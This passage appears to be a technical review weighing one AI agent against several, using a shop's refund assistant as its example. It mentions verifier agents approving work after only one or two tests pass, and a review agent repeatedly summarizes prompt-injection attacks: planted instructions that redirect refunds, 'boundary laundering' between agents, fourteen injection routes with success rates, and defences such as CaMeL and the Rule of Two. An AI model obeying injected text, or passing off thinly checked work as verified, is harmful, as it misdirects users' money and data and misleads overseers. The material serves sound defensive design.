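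A length limit would protect the shop less well than these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that the strongest models seldom follow a short injection. That may be true when the injected instruction is unrelated to the task, such as an instruction to delete a file during a bug fix. But an instruction to use a different refund account is short and looks like part of the task.

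Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowers success rates less with stronger models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early, because the program could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one.

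### When protected agents talk to each other

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each using CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider.

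The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans as without the attack. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model read the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

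In a system where agents call other agents as tools, untrusted text that one agent reads can change another agent's plan, even if every agent uses CaMeL. There is provably at least one user request that allows this whenever one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text and agents can build instructions from tool results.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if it depends on any tool result. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planning model can't read it. The data keeps its labels through the handoff. For the shop, the instruction might be "pay the refund described in the attached data", and the planning model wouldn't receive the details.

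They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that spreads the tools over several agents, with 949 attacks per model. Averaged across five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

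Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without protection, so this test can't show how much the design helps the newest models against stronger attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's rules about data. Without those rules, multi-CaMeL would stop an email from adding a payment to the shop's plan, but not from supplying the account number for a payment already in it. The method doesn't yet cover agents that share a database, such as the shop's customer records.

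A second agent therefore protects the shop only if the handoff is narrow and the powers are really divided. Boundary laundering shows that dividing the powers isn't enough if the handoff is wide. Cheng and Tsao's single agent had a narrow handoff, in the form of a structured summary, but it kept its email tool, and 92 of the 649 attacks still succeeded. Powers can also be divided in design but not in practice. In the Now Assist case, the agent that read the ticket couldn't edit records, but the system found another agent that could.

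### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured several defences together. Their system analyses financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialists, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They tested 14 injection routes, with 50 attack texts on each. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

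| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates |
|---|---|
| User's input | Overriding instructions (22%), posing as a system message (18%), changing the task midway (16%) |
| Tool results | Retrieved documents (48%), responses from outside services (44%), tool descriptions (42%), unexpected new fields (38%) |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in a reply (36%), imitating system formatting (34%), replies long enough to crowd out instructions (28%), requests outside the normal chain (26%) |
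| Orchestrator's decisions | Sending work to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the combined result (28%), preventing the task from ending (24%) |

The average was 31.2%, even though each agent's instructions told it to reject unauthorized requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences. They signed each message cryptographically and attached a record of its origin, filtered text at every agent's boundary, limited each agent's tools to its role, and monitored messages for unusual patterns.

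| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the figures in the bottom row average about 3.2% when each route counts equally. One of these numbers is probably wrong, though the reduction is large either way.

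Limiting tools by role stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool but left attacks through messages at 31%. It can't stop a confused deputy, such as the shop's actor, from misusing a tool its role allows.

The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the message is free of injected text. If the shop's reader included the planted account in its summary, the summary would still carry a valid signature. Paul and Nandy say that signing blocks three of the four message routes. If the fourth stayed at 28%, the average across all four couldn't fall below 7%, but they report 2.8%. Signing may have done so well because many of the test attacks lacked a valid signature, whereas an injection copied by a genuine agent would have one.

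The four defences added 225 milliseconds to a run of about 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content, so about 29% of harmless runs with 15 messages between agents would have at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system still completed.

The baseline rates are probably too high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest rate among the three for each route. The protected rates may be too low for a determined attacker, because they refined their attack texts against the agents' instructions but not against the four defences. All the figures come from one system, on which the same two authors evaluated both the attacks and the defences.

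## What happens when one agent is given more tools instead?

A single agent with more tools can't lose details in a handoff, and there is no second agent to mistake an injected instruction for a request from another agent. But each extra tool takes up context and gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong one. If the agent follows an injected instruction, the attacker can use all of its tools.

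### What a tool costs the agent

An agent can use a tool only if it knows about it, so the software normally puts a description of each tool's name, purpose and inputs into the context before the work starts. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools for five workplace services take up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. Anthropic has seen descriptions take up 134,000 tokens in one of its own setups.

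Similar tools are also easy to confuse. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it incorrect inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) uses that term for cases where tools or agents that work well separately do worse together. Its survey of 1,470 MCP servers found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers.

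Tool results also take up context, and a very long one can crowd out earlier material. Half of the tools that the survey could test returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766 per call, more than GPT-5's context can hold. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 replies without an error flag as describing errors. The share is probably lower in normal use, because the researchers had no login for many of the services. Still, a single agent that mistakes an error message for data can start a chain of mistakes without any other agent involved.

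### Does accuracy fall as the list grows?

It fell steeply in one experiment with older models. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the right entry from lists of 5 to 200 skills. (A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, with a short description that helps the agent decide when to use it.) Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fits the results with the curve

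accuracy = *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)^*γ*),

where *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy on a short list, *κ* is the length at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls. The fitted *κ* was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

Li's fitted curve looks more gradual than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical number of skills and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve puts accuracy at about 90% with 20 skills, 70% with 50 and 45% with 100, and it falls fastest somewhere between 30 and 45. A builder with 50 similar skills would therefore already gain accuracy by removing some.

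How similar the skills are seems to matter more than how many there are. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Adding one similar skill for each original lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63. Similarity may also explain the 20% score on the longest list. Li built those 200 skills from 40 categories with five variants each, so a model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five variants would score 20%.

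Collections of real tools appear to confuse models less. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), accuracy on a set of public web services fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. In *JTPRO* (2026), as a list grew from 500 to 1,000 tools, models mainly got worse at choosing a tool, and they still filled in the inputs well when they chose correctly. *ComplexMCP* (2026) added irrelevant tools to tasks for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, and success declined for several of them.

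The newest models may be less sensitive to which tools they have, at least in programming. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed either the file-editing tools or the command line. The number of tasks solved differed from the control runs by at most one, probably because each set of tools could do most of what the other could. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 of 25 tasks with one useful tool server and two it didn't need, 9 with only the useful server, and 6 with no servers. Differences that small could be due to chance, but neither result suggests that a few spare tools do much harm.

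Adding a tool can also improve results enough to justify the extra tokens. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents a program that finds every place where a piece of code is used. On tasks that required a complete list of such places, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which penalizes both missed places and false ones, rose from 0.706 to 0.778, while token use rose 19%. When the agents could choose which tool to use, they used the new one about half the time on these tasks and almost never on tasks where a plain text search was enough.

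### Making tools easier to tell apart

The easiest remedy is to merge tools that overlap and rename the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a tool badly named "query_db_orders" and described as "Execute order query". In the better version, the description explains that the tool searches customer orders by date, status or amount, and lists what it returns. Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each tool's name, so that two tools called "search" stay distinct. *JTPRO* rewrites the tool descriptions and the agent's instructions together, which raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini by 13.2 points with 1,000 tools. Sample calls help with inputs that a description leaves unclear, such as the format of a date. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

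Grouping skills helps when the list is long. Li had the models choose a group first and then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The groups contained near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one of them counted as correct, so some choices recorded as errors would have given the user the right answer.

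### Loading descriptions on demand

Anthropic's tool search keeps most tool descriptions out of the context until the agent needs them. The developer registers every tool but marks the rarely used ones as deferred. At the start, the context contains only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and the few tools the agent uses constantly. When the agent needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the software loads the full descriptions of the matches, usually three to five. The table shows Anthropic's figures for a library of more than 50 tools and the results of its separate accuracy tests on large libraries.

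| | All descriptions loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Context used, including the tools found | about 77,000 tokens | about 8,700 tokens |
| Accuracy, Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

Tool search removed 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's, so it helped the stronger model nearly as much by this measure, even though that model gained only about a third as many points. These are internal tests, and Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks they covered.

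The search can fail to find the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested automatic shortlists drawn from 3,251 tools, and a list of five contained the right one only 64.7% of the time. Longer lists would include the right tool more often but make it harder to pick out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five. An agent with a search tool can search again with different words, which a fixed shortlist doesn't allow. Very large collections need to be filtered. The full list of Alibaba Cloud's tools no longer fitted into the model's context at 752 tools, whereas filtering first kept accuracy at 81.6% with 3,616.

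*Harness Engineering* (2026) found independent versions of tool search in OpenAI's Codex and in Hermes, which switches to searching when tool descriptions would fill more than a tenth of the context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), tool search is now on by default in Claude Code, although older models and some company deployments still load every tool. Anthropic's warning about 15 to 20 tools therefore applies mainly to tools the agent sees all at once. A company with 60 tools can try tool search before adding a second agent. Anthropic sees little benefit from tool search when an agent has fewer than ten tools or uses all of them in every session, and both conditions apply to the shop.

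When tools return long results, Anthropic lets the agent write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the relevant data. For example, to find out who overspent a travel budget, an agent would otherwise read more than 2,000 expense items for 20 people. The program adds them up outside the context and returns two or three names. On complex research tasks, this method cut average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), 11 of 14 models did at least as well when they called tools from code, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10.6 points. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points, so whether the method helps depends on the model.

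### Skills in place of agents

Skills apply the same idea to instructions. The agent always sees each skill's short description but loads the full instructions only when the description fits the task. The shop could write one skill for damaged goods and another for late deliveries instead of creating an agent for each.

Li tested whether one model with skills could replace a small team of agents. Each team had three or four agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and Li turned each agent's role into a skill for a single copy of that model.

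| Task | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, one model | Tokens, team | Tokens, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single model used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half as long. However, it did everything in one response, with a section for each role, so it never had to choose or load a skill. The experiment mostly shows that one well-structured prompt can replace several agents on fairly easy tasks. The programming score is weak evidence because a program only needed valid syntax to count as correct.

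According to Li, the replacement should work when the agents can take turns, share one history and run on the same model. It fails for teams that need independent parallel attempts, opposing sides in a debate, different models, or information that some agents must not see.

Because of that last exception, a single agent can't faithfully replace the shop's three agents if the shop split them for security. The actor's job depends on not seeing the stranger's email, but a single agent with reading, research and payment skills would still have that email in its context when it pays. Separating the instructions into skills still leaves one agent with all the powers.

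### A subagent called like a tool

A main agent can call a subagent the way it would call a database, which is a middle option between using one agent and using a team of equals. The order-lookup agent in Anthropic's customer-support example works this way. It returns one short summary and then stops.

A system in which the main agent calls a subagent as a tool is still a multi-agent system, since the subagent has its own context and there is a handoff in each direction. The main agent decides when to call, sends one request and gets one result. The subagent can't contact anyone else or resume the conversation later, whereas a peer keeps its context over many messages and can write to other agents on its own initiative. Errors and injected instructions can still return in the subagent's result, but they can't circulate through a long exchange as they can among peers.

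Anthropic recommends such a subagent when a lookup produces over 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant, and it is clear what to extract. In the shop, an ordinary function could extract the item, price and date without a second model. A subagent makes more sense when deciding what matters takes judgment, as with a long history of complaints.

Splitting tools among subagents doesn't remove the problem of choosing, either. Anthropic suggests dividing 40 or more tools among specialist agents, one for each business platform, but warns that the orchestrator may then send a request to the wrong specialist. Microsoft Research describes a system whose orchestrator can reach GitHub through a browser agent, a command-line agent or a specialized GitHub agent. The orchestrator has to choose among them at every step, and a change made through one may not show up in another. Kim and colleagues argue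 that coordination overhead is greatest on tasks with many tools, though their evidence for this is weak.

### When one agent holds every power

More tools also increase what an injected instruction can make an agent do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that users can meet all three conditions without noticing, because MCP encourages them to combine tools from different sources. A tool that is harmless alone can become dangerous when another is added. One MCP server for GitHub met all three conditions by itself, since it could read public comments, access private projects and publish changes.

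Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out attacks. He considers a filter that stops 95% of them a failure, because an attacker can look for the other 5%. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which he discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), supports this view. It tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Willison would rather remove one of the three conditions, usually the ability to send data out. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) praises, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop an injection from reaching the model or changing its answer.

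The shop's refund attack shows what the trifecta leaves out. The planted sentence steals money without revealing any private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third condition. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

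If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta based the rule on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. That guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

| Properties kept | What the shop's agent could do |
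|---|---|
| B and C | Look up accounts and pay refunds, working only from employees' notes |
| A and C | Read customers' emails and act in a test system, with no access to real accounts or payments |
| A and B | Read emails and accounts, and draft a refund for an employee to approve |

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

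The reply answers the objection, but it means the rule offers fewer choices than "pick two" suggests. If B includes every system that matters, a refund tool gives an agent both B and C. For agents that take important actions, the rule then comes down to whether untrusted text gets in and whether a consequential action can follow. This is still useful advice, and close to the privilege rule that David C endorses.

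Human approval, the rule's fallback, may protect less than people expect. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the participants refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode, in which Claude Code makes these decisions without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day might do no better than the participants did.

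Anthropic's results also challenge the idea that combining all three conditions is always dangerous. It commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could recognize a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project's setup. Repeated attempts at one scenario also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 720 attempts are weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be. Even if all 72 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

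Splitting the work between two agents doesn't automatically satisfy Meta's rule. The shop's reader would have only property A, and its actor would have only B and C. But if the reader's note repeats what a customer wrote, the actor gains A as well.

### The two refund assistants side by side

The table compares the shop's single agent with its chain of three. It assumes 500 tokens of instructions per agent, 950 for each of three tool descriptions, 200 for the email, 2,000 for the full order record and 50 for each handoff note. It leaves out the agents' own reasoning. The figures in brackets are for a lookup tool that returns only 75 tokens.

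| | One agent | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|
| Largest context, in tokens | 5,550 (3,625) | 3,500 (1,650) |
| All contexts together | 5,550 (3,625) | 6,650 (4,725) |
| Handoffs | 0 | 2 |
| The agent that pays can reread the email | Yes | No |
| Powers of the agent that reads the email | Account lookup and refunds | None beyond reading email |
| Powers an injection reaches if the notes repeat it | Account lookup and refunds | Account lookup and refunds |

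A better lookup tool reduces the single agent's context to about the size of the largest context in the original chain. All of these contexts are tiny for a model that can read hundreds of thousands of tokens, so neither context size nor the number of tools is a reason for this shop to split the work.

The powers in the last two rows depend on how the shop designs its tools. A refund tool that accepts only a damaged item from the order and pays only the account on file would limit the damage from a single agent as tightly as the typed form does for the chain. A lookup tool that opens only that customer's account would prevent the agent from reading other people's records.

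Some abilities, such as writing free-form emails to suppliers, can't be narrowed this way because the text itself can do harm.

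## Which criteria decide whether a second agent is justified?

Anthropic, Cognition, OpenAI and Microsoft have published advice on when to use more than one agent. All four tell most developers to try a single agent first. They differ on what justifies adding another, and their advice conflicts for the shop's refund assistant.

### What the four companies advise

In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic reports from its own deployments that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarize results for each other. Anthropic finds that splitting work between agents is consistently worthwhile in three situations: one subtask fills the context with material that later subtasks don't need, parts of the work can run in parallel, or specialization helps an agent choose tools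 or stay on task. Specialization includes separating jobs whose instructions conflict, such as patient customer support and strict compliance checking. In other situations, Anthropic says, the drawbacks of coordination usually outweigh the benefits.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was at first more opposed. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that agents should share their full records, not just messages. He also argued that every action involves unstated decisions that can conflict with another agent's. His example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine them. Giving both subagents the whole task might prevent them from misunderstanding it, but their styles could still clash because neither sees the other's choices. Yan recommended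 using one agent to work through the task in order, with a second model to compress the history if it grew too long.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs were working at Cognition. In most of them, one agent makes all the changes while others review or advise. Cognition also has a manager agent that divides large projects among child agents. This design only loosely follows the rule that one agent makes all the changes, since each child works on its own piece, and Yan says making the results coherent took more work than expected. He still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

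OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent first, for example by reusing one set of instructions with different details filled in. It gives two main reasons to split the work among several agents: instructions with so many branches that the agent fails to follow them, and tools that the agent keeps confusing even after the developer has improved their names and descriptions.

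The decision tree in Microsoft's *Business plan for AI agents* begins with whether the task needs an agent at all, and assigns predictable, rule-bound work to ordinary code. Microsoft recommends starting with several agents if the system crosses security and compliance boundaries, involves several teams or will certainly grow. Very simple systems can use one agent without a test, and all others should first be tested with one. Microsoft hasn't been consistent about this. It dates its guidance on adopting agents to December 2025, but four months earlier a developer article from Microsoft (2025) claimed that the single-agent model "fundamentally breaks down" in modern business workflows.

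| Company | Starting point | Reasons to add agents | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One agent | Cluttered context, parallel work, specialization | Don't divide work by type |
| Cognition (2026) | One agent that makes all the changes | Fresh review, advice from another model, very large projects | Don't let several agents make changes in parallel |
| OpenAI | One agent with more tools | Heavily branching instructions, persistent tool confusion | Improve the tools first |
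| Microsoft | A test of one agent, with exceptions | Security boundaries, several teams, planned growth | Don't treat roles as a reason |

Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers use more tokens, so their advice to start with one agent goes against their short-term interest, which makes it a little more credible. But none of the four companies publishes a controlled comparison to support its criteria.

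The biggest disagreement is about permissions. Microsoft treats a security boundary as a reason to use multiple agents whatever the result of the single-agent test, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't list permissions as a reason to split work between agents.

They also differ on planning ahead. Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents* favours several agents for a system that covers, or is expected to cover, more than three to five distinct functions. Anthropic advises adding complexity only when evidence supports it. Anthropic's advice seems better here, because models improve quickly and a company could design around a limit that no longer exists. Having several teams is a stronger reason to use several agents, since each team can update its own agent independently. But teams could often get the same independence by each maintaining a tool or skill for one shared agent.

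### Parts that can run in parallel

A developer can list the parts of a task and check which could start from the original request alone. If most parts depend on another part's result, multiple agents will spend much of their time waiting for those results or guessing them.

Parts of a task that agents could start at the same time may still have to fit together afterwards, as the Flappy Bird example shows. It is therefore safer to have agents read in parallel than write in parallel. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* advises against running agents in parallel if they can't reliably coordinate changes to shared data, or if nobody has decided how to settle conflicting results.

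How much a single agent misses and how long it takes are also worth measuring. Anthropic says the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness, and its multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation.

The evidence for this criterion is moderate. The criterion fits the gains that Kim and colleagues found on financial analysis and the losses on crafting tasks, but an orchestrator barely helped with web research, which also looks easy to divide. Independent parts seem to be necessary for a gain but not sufficient.

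### A context that would overflow or fill with clutter

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when a fresh context is worth a handoff. Let ε be the chance that a step fails, and let *g* = −ln(1 − ε), so that the losses from successive steps add up. If both systems have the same budget and writing the summaries costs nothing, a split pays when

Σ [*g*(one agent's context) − *g*(fresh agent's context)] > *h* × number of handoffs.

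The sum covers every step of the task, and *h* is the loss from one handoff. The left side is the accuracy that a single agent loses by keeping its whole history in context.

In Anchan and Sen's worked example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. They assume that a single agent's error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth, and that each handoff adds about a 2% chance of error. The table applies their model to a single agent and to a system that starts a new agent after every five transactions.

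| Transactions | Whole ledger correct, one agent | Whole ledger correct, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

With only three transactions and a new agent for each, the split loses, 93% to 97%.

Anchan and Sen then tested a real language model on a ledger task. They measured how the single agent's accuracy changed as its context grew and how much a handoff hurt performance. They predicted that splitting the work among agents that each handled five steps would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 steps. The split system won at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. This is good evidence for their predictive model on long tasks, but they tested only one language model on one task and didn't include ledgers short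 enough that the single agent was predicted to win.

A company can measure the same two things on its own work: accuracy at increasing context lengths and the loss from a handoff. It should define failure beforehand, because in a pilot by Anchan and Sen the decline was clear under one definition and undetectable under another. If accuracy stays flat as the context grows, context length is not a reason to split the work between agents.

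A fresh context doesn't require a second agent, either, because a single agent can summarize its own history and continue from the summary. Anthropic says this technique, called compaction, is already making context limits less of a problem. The evidence therefore supports clearing the context more strongly than adding an agent. A fair test would include a single agent that uses compaction.

How work is divided among agents can matter as much as whether it is divided. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context, while six automated multi-agent frameworks failed on it. On nearly all the tasks compared, the frameworks did worse than a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer, and the single model often cost less than a tenth as much.

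### An independent check

Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. He says review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context. The reviewer then starts with only the changes, looks up what else it needs, and can question an instruction that the coding agent accepted.

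This differs from his 2025 advice to share full records because the two agents have different jobs. A coding agent needs to know what other agents have decided, while a reviewer can benefit from not knowing the coding agent's reasons. The coding agent still needs its full context to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. Yan warns that without this filtering, the agents can loop endlessly or do work nobody asked for.

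Yan plays down the risk that two copies of a model share the same biases, but researchers have found correlated errors between models, which suggests he is too optimistic. He doesn't report how many of the reviewer's complaints were false, or how many bugs the agent that wrote the code would have found if told to look again.

That last comparison is the one to run first. A developer can collect finished work with known errors, have the original agent review it again, and then have a fresh agent review it. If both find the same errors, the second agent adds nothing. If an ordinary program can run the tests, the check may not need an agent.

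Anthropic calls the verification subagent one of the few multi-agent patterns that consistently work well across fields, because it needs little more than the finished work and the criteria for checking it. Its most serious failure is approving work after only one or two tests pass, so Anthropic advises developers to explicitly instruct it to run all the tests. Anthropic also says that stronger orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly evaluate a subagent's work themselves.

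Yang and Shi also cite customer-service work by Kang and colleagues, in which checkers that compared an agent's actions with the conversation raised scores on airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. The unchecked agent didn't get the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain. Overall, the support is moderate for a checker with its own evidence or tests, and weak for one that only rereads what the first agent wrote.

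### Different permissions

For each agent, a developer can write down who might have written the text it reads and what its most dangerous tool can do. OpenAI suggests rating tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether they can change anything, whether someone can reverse the change, what permissions they need and how much money is at stake. An agent that reads strangers' text and has a high-risk tool is a candidate for splitting into two agents.

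Microsoft notes that a single agent needs permission for everything it might have to do. According to its guidance, separate agents limit how far a security breach spreads, as in a financial company where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Whether this separation works depends on what the first agent can pass to the second.

In one design that OpenAI describes, for example, a triage agent transfers the latest conversation along with the task. OpenAI's sample order agent, which can start a refund, would receive the customer's own words. This avoids the loss of context that Yan worries about, but it also delivers any injected instruction to the agent with the refund tool.

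The evidence for this criterion is strong when the handoff is narrow. The typed form that Jacob and colleagues tested stopped every attack, though it also kept the agents from finishing many bug-fixing tasks. The evidence is weak when separate agents exchange free text. In Yang and Shi's study, giving one agent sole control of the database made no detectable difference to the number of wrong changes.

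Restricting an agent's tools may remove the need to split its work between two agents. A developer should therefore test attacks against the original agent, the same agent with restricted tools, and the split system. Some of the attacks on the split system should be written to survive the handoff between agents.

### Too many tools

The tool counts the companies give, such as Anthropic's 15 to 20, are loose guidelines. OpenAI has seen some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools and others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. How often an agent picks the wrong tool is a better guide than how many tools it has. Rerunning old tasks after adding a tool is a useful test, since Anthropic treats a drop in performance on them as a sign that the agent has reached its limit.

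Before adding a second agent, the developer should merge overlapping tools, rewrite the tool descriptions and try tool search. If these changes eliminate the errors, they are no longer a reason to add one.

When an orchestrator routes requests to specialists, their gain in accuracy has to make up for its routing mistakes. Suppose one agent picks the right tool 88% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 did with tool search, and specialists with shorter tool lists would do so 97% of the time. The orchestrator must then send at least 91% of requests to the right specialist (0.88/0.97) to match the single agent's accuracy.

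This criterion has the weakest support of the five. Anthropic says that dividing more than 40 tools among specialist agents resolves tool-selection errors, but it gives no figures for this, although it has published figures for tool search.

### Why "planner" and "reviewer" are not reasons

It is easy to design a team of agents around job titles before finding a problem that needs a team. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Microsoft warns that distinct roles don't automatically justify separate agents, because a single agent can often switch between roles.

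According to Yan, many coding tools in 2024 had a similar division of labour, with a large model describing an edit and a small model applying it. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions and made the wrong edit. By 2025, a single model more often did both jobs.

Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes how the feature should work. Separate agents can build the visible part of a website and the server behind it if they start from an exact specification of how the two parts will communicate.

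A separate reviewing agent is justified if it has something the writing agent lacks, such as a fresh context, its own documents or different permissions. If both would have the same text, tools and model, the developer can add the reviewing instructions to the writing agent's loop and compare the results with those from two agents.

Using a different model can also justify a second agent, usually because it saves money. OpenAI currently recommends that GPT-5.6 Terra talk to the user and delegate harder tasks to GPT-6 Astra. Cognition tried a similar arrangement with its fast model SWE-1.5, which could ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for advice. Yan says it didn't really work, because the weaker model was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask. The arrangement worked well when both models were strong. A company that wants to save money this way should measure how many of the cheaper model's mistakes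 occur on tasks that model would not delegate.

### The refund assistant

Answering Microsoft's opening question may show that the shop needs no agents. If customers reported damage on a web form, ordinary code could pay the refund.

If the shop keeps accepting emails, one agent is the better choice for performance, because the steps depend on each other, the context is small and there are only three tools. The researcher agent isn't clearly needed, since an ordinary function can look up an order. Microsoft also advises against chains when a single agent could handle the few stages, or when nothing stops later agents from working with an early error. Both conditions apply to the shop's chain of three agents.

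The 45% threshold wouldn't help the shop decide, because the gains it predicted did not appear in Yang and Shi's customer-service test.

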